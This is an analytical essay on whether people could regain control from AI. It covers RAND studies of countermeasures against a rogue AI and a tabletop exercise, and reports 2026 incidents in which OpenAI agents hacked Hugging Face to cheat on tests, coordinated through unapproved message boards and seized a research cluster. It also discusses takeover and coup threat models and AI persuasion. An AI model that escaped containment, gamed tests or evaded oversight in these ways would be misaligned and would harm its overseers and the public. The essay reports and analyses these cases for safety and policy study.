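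Whether AI builds or erodes skills seems to depend on how people use it. Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants who worked with AI. Those who used it throughout their work, but questioned and extended its answers, learned new skills in working with AI. Those who gave it selected tasks and made the judgements themselves got better at their own profession. Those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement gained neither kind of skill.

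A delegate could still fail in the way Christiano describes. Its maker can easily measure whether clients are satisfied, but not whether they got what they would have wanted on reflection. A tenant might be happy with a delegate that negotiated a bad lease but made it sound good. People could compare delegates from different companies or ask a human lawyer to check some leases. Those checks work only while somebody can recognise a bad lease, so AI delegates would help most if people adopted them early and kept checking them.

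### Whether elections and courts would be enough

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of legal company for AI agents, argues against the worry about gradual disempowerment that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters do not have to be economically useful to have influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their pensions.

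Public money from a source other than taxes need not destroy democracy either, as Norway's huge oil and gas income shows. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, it still taxes its citizens heavily, and its government still needs workers, soldiers and officials. It is therefore good evidence that established institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could survive if the state hardly needed its citizens' taxes or work.

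Democratic institutions have already corrected one serious misuse of automated decisions. Dutch authorities used a system that wrongly flagged childcare benefit claimants as possible fraudsters. Parliament and journalists investigated, and the government resigned in 2021. The correction came only after years of harm to thousands of families, and it depended on human investigators who could understand what had happened and officials who would act on their findings.

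Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue after the people who carry out voters' decisions had gone. A large majority might vote to return decisions about benefits to human officials. But if AI systems draft the law, interpret it and run the benefits office, the new minister may have no staff to make the change. The vote would still matter if she could recruit staff and if judges could enforce the law against the companies that ran the system.

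People would be better placed in one respect than after a hostile takeover, because the AI systems might not resist. Their opponents would mostly be other people, such as shareholders, officials who relied on AI, and voters who feared losing their incomes. Democracies have overruled such groups before. If the systems also sought influence, as Christiano fears some would, a majority might discover this only when it tried to switch the systems off.

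### Signs that reversal is still possible

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would show how much control people had handed over, but finding out whether they could take it back would also require looking at what they could still do, as in the following examples.

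| Area | Sign that people could still reverse course | Sign that they might be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Officials withdraw an AI system and it stays withdrawn | Officials give the order and nobody is able to carry it out |
| Skills | Essential trades train as many people as they lose | Only retired people remember how to do the work |
| Public money | Governments still rely on taxes from people's work | A few AI companies pay for nearly everything |
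| Information | Independent people can check what AI reports | Every check relies on AI from the same few makers |
| Essential services | A water company can run for a week without AI | Even a short trial would endanger lives |

Some of these signs could be good while others were bad. A country might train plenty of engineers but have a government that ignored them, or it might hold honest elections but have no engineers. Skills would probably take longest to restore, so a shortage of trainees would be an early reason for concern even if elections and courts still worked well.

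A successful reversal would be better evidence than any of the statistics, provided that it required a sacrifice. AI-run institutions might let people overrule them on small matters indefinitely, so a council replacing its parking software would show very little. It would be much stronger evidence if a parliament made its largest taxpayer give up a profitable AI system and could still pay for schools and hospitals a year later.

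## What governments could do against an AI that has spread

A parliament can order a company to withdraw an AI system because the company knows where the system runs. If a rogue AI copied itself to thousands of computers in dozens of countries, no owner could carry out such an order, and governments would need another way to stop it. No government has ever had to do this, so the evidence consists of a technical study of extreme measures, a role-playing exercise for American officials and researchers, and the records of AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026.

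In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's research on extinction, asks what would have to be true for each of three measures to stop a rogue AI. The United States could set off nuclear weapons in space, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI to fight the rogue one. These measures might work worldwide, and the United States could perhaps take them alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, that it is about to cause a catastrophe, and that it can keep running without human maintenance.

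### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends high voltages through wires and can destroy the equipment connected to them. A government might use these pulses to wreck the computers, communications and power lines that an AI depends on. Few other measures would let one country do so much damage to an AI so quickly.

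The pulse's field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. That would produce 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, perhaps enough to destroy small components attached to it. But a building with metal walls and no windows would cut the field inside to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large data centres, the most likely targets, may provide especially good shielding. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. He concludes that the only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

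Each explosion would also have a strong effect over only a small area. Even at the best height, the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it strongly would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions. Covering all of it would take 1,500. The attacker would also have to pause between explosions, because each one disturbs the atmosphere, which must recover before the next pulse can work properly. Nobody knows how long these pauses would need to be, and an AI that survived the first explosions could use them to prepare.

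The pulses would do enormous harm to people, cutting off the electricity, telephones and computers they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer therefore thinks the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover first. Other nuclear powers would also see American warheads exploding over their territory, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. They might fire back unless the United States had already convinced them of its reasons.

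Vermeer's scenario makes the first of these problems worse. An AI that could run without human maintenance would probably cope with a general collapse better than people would. An AI that still needed human engineers would be more vulnerable, but the engineers might be able to stop it by refusing to work. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut off the electricity there without detonating anything.

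### Shutting down the internet

A government might try to shut down the internet to stop an AI from copying itself and coordinating its existing copies. CBS News' experts expected the internet's variety to protect it from an AI, but that variety would also protect it from a government, because there is no central switch. Vermeer looks at the parts of the network that come closest to being a central switch.

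The largest network companies constantly tell other networks which addresses they can reach. If they all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. Automatic monitoring might reverse the change, and a capable AI could find routes through the many smaller networks.

The internet's directory, which turns a website's name into a numerical address, looks easier to attack. Twelve organisations run the 13 servers at the top of it. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most requests would fail only after about a day. Even then, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so people would lose far more than the AI would.

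Governments could also disconnect internet exchange points and cables. More than 1,000 exchange points join the world's networks, and companies run or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That could seriously hamper an AI that needed to move large amounts of data. But satellites and private connections would keep working, and he considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

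Even a complete shutdown would leave the AI on every computer it had already reached. Suppose it occupies 10,000 machines and search teams clear 99.9% of them before reconnecting the network. Ten machines would still carry the AI, and if the number of copies doubled every hour, it would be back on 10,000 machines in about ten hours. The search teams would also have to work without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, traffic control, emergency services and factories would be failing, so the government would be under pressure to reconnect too early.

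### Sending AI after AI

A government could instead release software that spreads from computer to computer, as the rogue AI does. Vermeer describes one version called digital vermin, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would copy themselves onto every machine they could reach and use up computing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would have to rewrite their own code as the AI learned to remove them.

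Vermeer would like the vermin to have an off switch for use after the crisis, but he considers it optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it first. Without one, people might defeat the AI and still have computers full of vermin. Hospitals and water companies that shared machines with the AI would also lose computing time during the fight.

He also imagines a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It might have an important advantage, because a government could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal computing time from scattered machines. That advantage would last only as long as people controlled the data centres. Against a dominant AI, the hunter would probably have less computing power than its target.

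The hunter AI would need enough freedom to beat an opponent that obeyed no rules, but that freedom might let it become a second rogue AI. Vermeer doubts that anyone can make a hunter both strong enough and controllable. Nobody has built one, so this is speculation. But people used AI to investigate other AIs in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The response to the attack went well in some ways. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI tools helped to detect the attack and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff switched to a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

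The later outside investigation, which OpenAI invited three people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to carry out, was less reassuring. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because there was far too much material for people to read in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying but were not confident they would have caught it. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist Hjalmar Wijk says the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysing it.

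That AI only had to read old records, but a hunter would face a live rogue AI that could tailor its arguments to the hunter. The rogue AI might therefore be able to recruit the hunter instead of fighting it.

### Ordinary measures in many places

Vermeer suggests using the measures together, starting with the hunters, then restricting the internet to limit the AI's spread, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The measures could interfere with each other, because hunters need a network to travel through and a pulse might destroy the computers they run on. Vermeer concludes that no existing option is likely to be reliable, even in combination, although he gives specialised AI a somewhat better chance than the others.

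He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks from one another. He also excludes attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks a complete strategy probably needs them. He briefly considered missile strikes on power stations and computing sites but set them aside because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

Vermeer's conclusion therefore applies to dramatic measures that one country could take quickly, and is much weaker evidence against thousands of ordinary measures. An electricity company can cut off a data centre without help from the army. If many countries cut off every suspected site at the same time, the AI could lose much of its computing power while people kept most of theirs. The countries would have to agree on the list of sites and keep them switched off during the search. He expects that planning with other countries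 before a crisis could make such responses possible.

Governments could also focus on protecting what an AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that engineers can design practical defences for critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. Such defences would also help against a hostile country or company that used AI as a weapon. But they would have to cover every vital system, and they would not remove the AI itself.

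All these measures require power companies, network operators and soldiers who still obey human governments. A dominant AI might command them instead. The measures are therefore mainly useful for stopping a takeover before it is complete, or for fighting back from places the AI does not yet rule.

### Why officials first had to know who was responsible

Before using any of these measures, a government would have to recognise that it was fighting an AI. RAND examined this problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In one run all 11 participants came from government, while in another only one of the 12 did.

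The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, an unknown attacker interferes with self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their goals are unknown.

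During the first turn, almost every decision depended on whom the players blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks everywhere, which the United States could hardly ask for while preparing to fight China.

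Acting on the most likely explanation would be risky. If intelligence agencies thought there was a 60% chance that China was responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI was, officials who acted against China would have a 40% chance of threatening the country whose help they most needed. An AI that understood this could plant evidence against China. Waiting for certainty would also be dangerous because more attacks might come in the meantime, and the players said this worry would push them towards more aggressive action.

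The players therefore looked for responses that would be useful whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. None of these would offend a country that turned out to be innocent. But isolating a data centre could interrupt services people relied on, and the players wanted to understand such side effects better.

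### What the officials did not have

In every run, the players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting them all down. They did not know which machines were in use, which were most at risk, or how to reach the companies responsible for them, many of which might be abroad. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, since an AI might already control the software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. The Indian Express mentions a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would create a way to shut down dangerous AI models. But such a shutdown might not reach copies on other people's computers.

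The players also wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so the government might have to ask for help from the firm whose AI had escaped. The players had no communications they could be sure the AI had not compromised, and no backup systems for finance, food and health care. They had no private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, and no agreed rules for fighting an opponent that existed only in computers. They worried that other countries would exploit the confusion.

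The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread as far as the one in the scenario. This agrees with Vermeer's paper but adds little support for it, because Vermeer helped to write the report on the exercise and the organisers decided how far the AI had spread. The exercise is better evidence that experienced people didn't know what they could switch off or whom to call.

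In two of the runs, the players discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians should help defend the country, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI might use. Others objected that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis, or make the violence worse. They never settled the disagreement, but both groups thought the government would need a clear message.

Much would depend on whether people could tell which machines were dangerous. Smashing a delivery drone would harm hardly anyone, but smashing a water pump's controls might harm the neighbours more than the AI. The government could announce which machines to break, but an AI might fake such announcements. Gary Marcus told CBS News that AI might impersonate people and issue false commands.

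### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, nine months after RAND published the exercise, two companies faced a much smaller version of the same problem. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to this attempt to cheat.

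*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that METR counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked the company. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The failures mattered little because the agents could try so many things so quickly.

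Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to notice the problem earlier. The table compares what the agents did with what people knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this, but the staff who dealt with a related problem in July did not know how important it was |
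| 27 June | Moved through OpenAI's network with the help of a message board | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then made a new message board after OpenAI rebuilt the service | OpenAI thought the repair was enough to restart its tests |
| 9–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face, and got into its main systems from 11 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July |
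| 13–19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July | OpenAI noticed on 19 July, connected the two attacks the next day and told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face knew early on that it was dealing with AI agents, but nobody found out whose they were for several more days. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without realising that its own agents had carried it out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies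 were investigating the same incident.

RAND's players learned who was responsible after a week because that was in the script. The real investigators needed almost as long, even though the companies were willing to help each other and no government was threatening war. If the agents had belonged to a secretive foreign company, Hugging Face might have waited far longer to find out.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the gaps the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords and keys. OpenAI stopped the tests, isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. The agents had run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and data it offers to the public. Inside OpenAI, they had read 956 stored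 secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

OpenAI's first repair shows why it can be hard to remove agents from a network. Rebuilding the overloaded service erased the agents' message board, but the staff in charge did not know what the board had been for, and the agents soon made another. Later, a different model in a separate test found something that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself new access. Governments clearing an AI from thousands of networks would have to find such leftovers in all of them.

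### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, although its review was still under way (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Its agents had also left messages for one another on websites belonging to others, including a chemistry teacher. In a case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times.

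Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached outside systems during tests. In one, a model broke into a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, took user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded harmful software that real computers installed. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching 141,000 test records with the help of AI. It missed the fourth, from January, in that search and found it only in August, while collecting records for METR.

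Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reports of AI systems escaping human control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Some of that increase may reflect greater interest after the Hugging Face attack. The count also doesn't measure how hard each incident was to stop.

### Why stopping these agents is weak evidence about dominance

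The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get better test results. Many had the answers days earlier but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained them. An agent with this goal has little reason to care what happens after the test, but an AI whose goal was to rule would have a strong reason to keep copies where nobody could switch them off, and to prevent people from coming back to look for them.

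People also kept nearly all their advantages. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own tests. Hugging Face had its own staff, computers and AI tools, and could call the police and outside experts. The electricity stayed on, and the two companies could talk to each other safely. People living under a dominant AI would start without most of these advantages, and regaining them would be a large part of recovering control.

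The list of known incidents is also incomplete, which makes recovery look easier than it is. If people caught and stopped every clumsy escape but missed the skilful ones, the public record would contain only escapes that had been stopped. The incident that Anthropic missed for seven months was apparently minor, but it shows that a company can overlook one even when searching its own records.

Outsiders have also checked only part of the Hugging Face case. METR's investigators examined the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings and the final containment therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its response worked.

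Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure people would get another warning before it was too late. Her percentage is an impression, since nobody can measure how close the agents' behaviour came to a takeover. Her view is compatible with the successful containment, because agents can get a long way towards a takeover while people can still stop them.

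The delays are stronger evidence than the recovery. These agents made thousands of failed attempts, overloaded a service and filled a message board with their plans, on computers belonging to OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies. OpenAI still took almost eight weeks from the first sighting in late May to recognise what was happening. An AI trying to stay hidden would probably leave far fewer signs.

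## Whether people could organise a resistance

The officials in RAND's exercise still worked for a government run by humans. If AI controlled the government, any attempt to recover control would have to start with people who had no army, no legal authority and perhaps no safe way to talk to each other. People have often been in that position under human rulers, and have sometimes won. Nobody has tried to resist a government controlled by AI, so the evidence consists of past campaigns against human rulers, arguments about whether their lessons carry over, and experiments on how easily AI can change people's minds.

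### Why rulers need obedience

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have no power of their own. A dictator cannot collect every tax, drive every train and guard every prison himself. Officials, workers and soldiers do these things for him out of habit, fear, self-interest or belief. In Sharp's view, resistance weakens the dictator when enough of them stop cooperating, and he listed 198 methods of nonviolent action.

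In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor of Germany. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off water and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his soldiers. If AI had run the ministries and the bank, only the strikers would have resisted him.

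Sharp's theory applies best to rulers who need the people they rule. An invader who wants land and brings his own settlers may not care whether the inhabitants work for him. A self-sufficient AI would be in a similar position, so the theory gives people reason for hope only while the AI still needs something from them.

### How often resistance has succeeded

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who had studied terrorism and civil war, began to test such ideas in 2006. Chenoweth suspected at the time that only violence had ever achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns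 succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

A campaign counted as a success only if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. Campaigns that won significant concessions, such as limited self-government, counted as limited successes. Many of these limited successes would amount to partial agency rather than recovery of control.

The success rates may be too high, because the data leave out movements that governments crushed before anyone recorded them. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the study's major limitation. For every 100 nonviolent campaigns on record, there would have to be about 104 unrecorded failures to bring the rate down to the violent one:

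53 ÷ (100 + 104) ≈ 0.26.

That many missing failures may seem unlikely for the twentieth century, but an AI that watched everyone might stop most movements at that early stage. The 53% figure would then be far too optimistic for people who had only begun to talk about resisting.

Resistance campaigns have also become less successful. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than half the time on average between 1940 and 2010, but did markedly worse from 2010 to 2016. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the success rates since 2010 at under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements. Average participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to about 1.3%. Movements also relied more on demonstrations,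 which are easier to arrange than strikes but often apply less pressure, and on social media, where governments could watch them.

Chenoweth is also known for the "3.5% rule". According to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, every campaign in the original data succeeded if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, an uprising in Brunei in 1962 and the protests in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014. The rule describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that a crowd of a certain size will win. Huge crowds may gather because a ruler already looks weak. Worldwide, 3.5% of the population would be about 290 million people.

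### Strikes

Strikes could work against an AI as long as it needed human labour, but it would need some workers much more than others. It could do most office work itself, so a strike by 100 million clerks might do far less damage than a strike by 50,000 technicians who maintained power stations and chip factories. The smaller group would be easier to organise, but also easier for the AI to control.

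Strikers also have to eat, and unions, neighbours and friendly shopkeepers have often supported them. But an AI that ran the payment system could freeze strikers' accounts within minutes without affecting anyone else's. Strikers would last longer in places that grew their own food and could trade without electronic money.

Workers could instead do their jobs slowly or badly, which is harder to punish because honest workers make mistakes too. If this disobedience followed a pattern, an AI could compensate for it, as Asimov's Machines do, so workers would have to vary when and how they disobeyed.

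### Soldiers who refuse orders

In 1986, soldiers in Manila refused to fire on huge crowds, and the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, fled the country. Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times as likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from only 94 campaigns. Defections may also be a result of a campaign's success, since soldiers may change sides because they see that the ruler is losing. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without such defections. In some of the European revolutions of 1989, for example, civilian officials may have abandoned the government even though the army did not.

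People who plan coups have always needed many others to join in or stand aside, and any of them might refuse or give the plot away. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would not need to persuade anybody. Developers might also build secret loyalties into systems that armies then bought and trusted. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

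Human soldiers disagree with one another, which can help a resistance begin. If 2% of a force of 1,000 soldiers refuse to shoot, the rest see 20 people refusing and can follow their example. A thousand copies of one AI would probably all make the same choice. This would usually help a ruler who commanded them, but if the developers had trained the AI to refuse unlawful orders and nobody had removed that training, the whole force might refuse at once.

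Armies still rely on people to operate nearly all their weapons, so soldiers could refuse orders for some time. But a ruler might need only enough armed machines to protect himself and his data centres from the soldiers he no longer trusted.

### When a few people rule through AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about human rulers. A dictator with robot soldiers would still grow old, his relatives might disapprove of him, and his deputies might want his job. If his machines obeyed whoever held a certain password or office, a rival who gained that password or office could take over the whole force. If an AI ruled for itself, there would be no human master for a rival to replace.

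That does not necessarily make a human ruler easier to remove. He could order his machines to defend him against everyone, including his family. A deputy who overthrew him might keep the machines and rule in the same way, in which case people would still not have recovered control.

A human ruler would also have to worry about his own AI. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for disloyal AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If he lost control, a resistance that had planned to overthrow him might find that killing him did not remove the AI from power.

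### Help from abroad

East Timor shows how much foreign support can matter. Indonesia invaded it in 1975. By 1980 its army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and close to a third of the Timorese had died. Resisters then turned increasingly to unarmed protest. In 1991 soldiers killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession, and a British film-maker recorded it. Campaigners in the United States helped persuade Congress to cut money for training Indonesian officers. After Indonesia's president, Suharto, fell in 1998, his successor came under heavy foreign pressure and allowed a vote, in which almost 80% chose independence. Militias then devastated the territory until an international force arrived, and East Timor became independent in 2002.

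On average, however, Stephan and Chenoweth found that sanctions and aid from foreign governments made no clear difference to whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Aid nearly tripled violent campaigns' chances of success, and sanctions more than doubled them, though the statistical evidence for both effects is weak. Their figures leave out support from charities, journalists and diplomats, which East Timor received.

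If an AI ruled only one country, sanctions might hurt it more than they would hurt a human dictator, because few countries can make advanced chips. Neighbours could also send the resistance weapons, radios and food. If AI ruled every country, outside help could come only from a rival AI with its own aims.

### Organising in secret

After the defeat of the armed resistance in East Timor, a surviving commander, Xanana Gusmão, crossed the territory on foot to ask people whether they would keep resisting. People under AI dominance might also have to organise in person, because an AI that controlled the phone network could read every message. Human secret police have usually collected more information than they could study, but an AI might study all of it and work out from cameras and phone locations who had met whom.

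Word of mouth can still spread quickly. If each member recruited one trusted person a month, a single organiser could have a movement of a million people in 20 months. The danger is that somebody would approach an informer. With a 1% risk at each approach, the chance of avoiding every informer is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

after 100 approaches, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A large movement would therefore have to assume that the AI knew about some of its members. It could limit the damage by dividing into small groups that knew very little about each other, but such groups would find it harder to agree on a plan or correct a bad one.

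People can sometimes coordinate without sending messages. In Leipzig in 1989, opponents of the East German government knew that others would gather after the Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church, so nobody had to announce each protest. If the time and place were regular, an AI would also know where to send its guards, so this method works best when many people can arrive before the guards can stop them, or when the guards hesitate.

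### Appeals to conscience

A human ruler who uses violence against unarmed people can lose support as bystanders join the protests, soldiers stop obeying and foreign governments object. Stephan and Chenoweth call this backfire. They note that a movement may have less influence if language, religion or culture separates it from its opponents. The Timorese tried to narrow that distance by learning Indonesian, studying at Indonesian universities and protesting alongside Indonesians who also wanted to be rid of Suharto.

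A resistance could make the same appeal to people who worked for an AI. The AI might respond by avoiding visible violence, or by hiding real recordings among thousands of convincing fakes. As machines replaced its human helpers, there would be fewer people close to power who could feel ashamed.

Appealing to the AI would make sense only if it cared about people. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that it might. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. If an AI seized power anyway, this would mainly show that its makers had failed to make it accept correction, and its other values might still be fairly good. People who seize power, by contrast, are more likely than most to be ruthless, and may enjoy cruelty or revenge. The essay leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less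 bad than a human one, but warns that future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, which would make good values less likely.

Even a kind AI might not give power back, because it could believe that it governed better than people would. It could still improve food or medical care in response to complaints. Williamson's humanoids care about people's safety but treat protest as an illness. Moral appeals might therefore be more likely to win people better conditions than to win back control.

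### Whether AI could talk people out of resisting

An AI might not need to crush a movement if it could persuade people not to join. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary people, top performers in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. The best performers in the expert groups could win £1,000.

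The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Debaters who then practised against the AI, and studied what it would have said in their place, still did about four points worse than it. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. This suggests the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

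In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A dominant AI could talk to people every day, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

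These results do not show that AI could make people accept a ruler they hated. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about policies and risked at most a pound. A worker considering a strike would also listen to her sister and colleagues, whom she might trust more than any AI, and she might refuse to talk to the AI at all.

But the AI would not have to convince everybody. Suppose that 5% of a country's population is ready to join a movement and the AI talks a third of them out of it. Participation falls to 3.3%, and some of the others may stay at home when they see the smaller crowd. The AI could also concentrate on technicians whose strike would hurt it, and tell each of them that the others had already decided to keep working.

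### What people would have in their favour

People would greatly outnumber any early robot force. In 2025 there was fewer than one humanoid robot for every 80,000 people. Even if there were 10 million robots, there would be more than 800 people for each one, though armed drones and vehicles would make the odds worse.

Superior numbers alone did not free people from human empires. In the early twentieth century, fewer than 200,000 British people governed about 300 million Indians, largely because Indians staffed the army, courts and railways. Robots in those jobs would keep working even if the population turned against them. But an AI with few robots would have to leave most places unguarded, and a crowd could gather in any of them.

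Local people would often know those places better than the AI. A retired lineman may remember an old cable missing from every map, and a farmer may know which track stays passable in winter. The AI could learn some of this from cameras and satellites, but not what people had never written down or said near a microphone.

Attacking machines might also do a resistance less political damage than attacking soldiers. Stephan and Chenoweth think violent campaigns do badly partly because they frighten the public and make security forces unite against them. A robot guard has no friends who would want revenge for its destruction. Still, the officials in RAND's exercise could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines.

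### Which methods would fail first

The table compares the main methods of resistance by what each needs and what could defeat it.

| Method | What it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by officials | Offices that depend on human staff | AI that can do the paperwork |
| Organising by phone or online | Messages that the AI cannot read | Control of the networks |
| Defection by soldiers and police | Human forces that could remove the ruler | Enough armed machines to hold them off |
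| Strikes | Essential work that machines cannot do | Self-sufficient AI |
| Foreign support | A free country with resources to spare | Dominance over the whole world |
| Moral appeal | A ruler or helpers who care about people | An indifferent AI with no human helpers |
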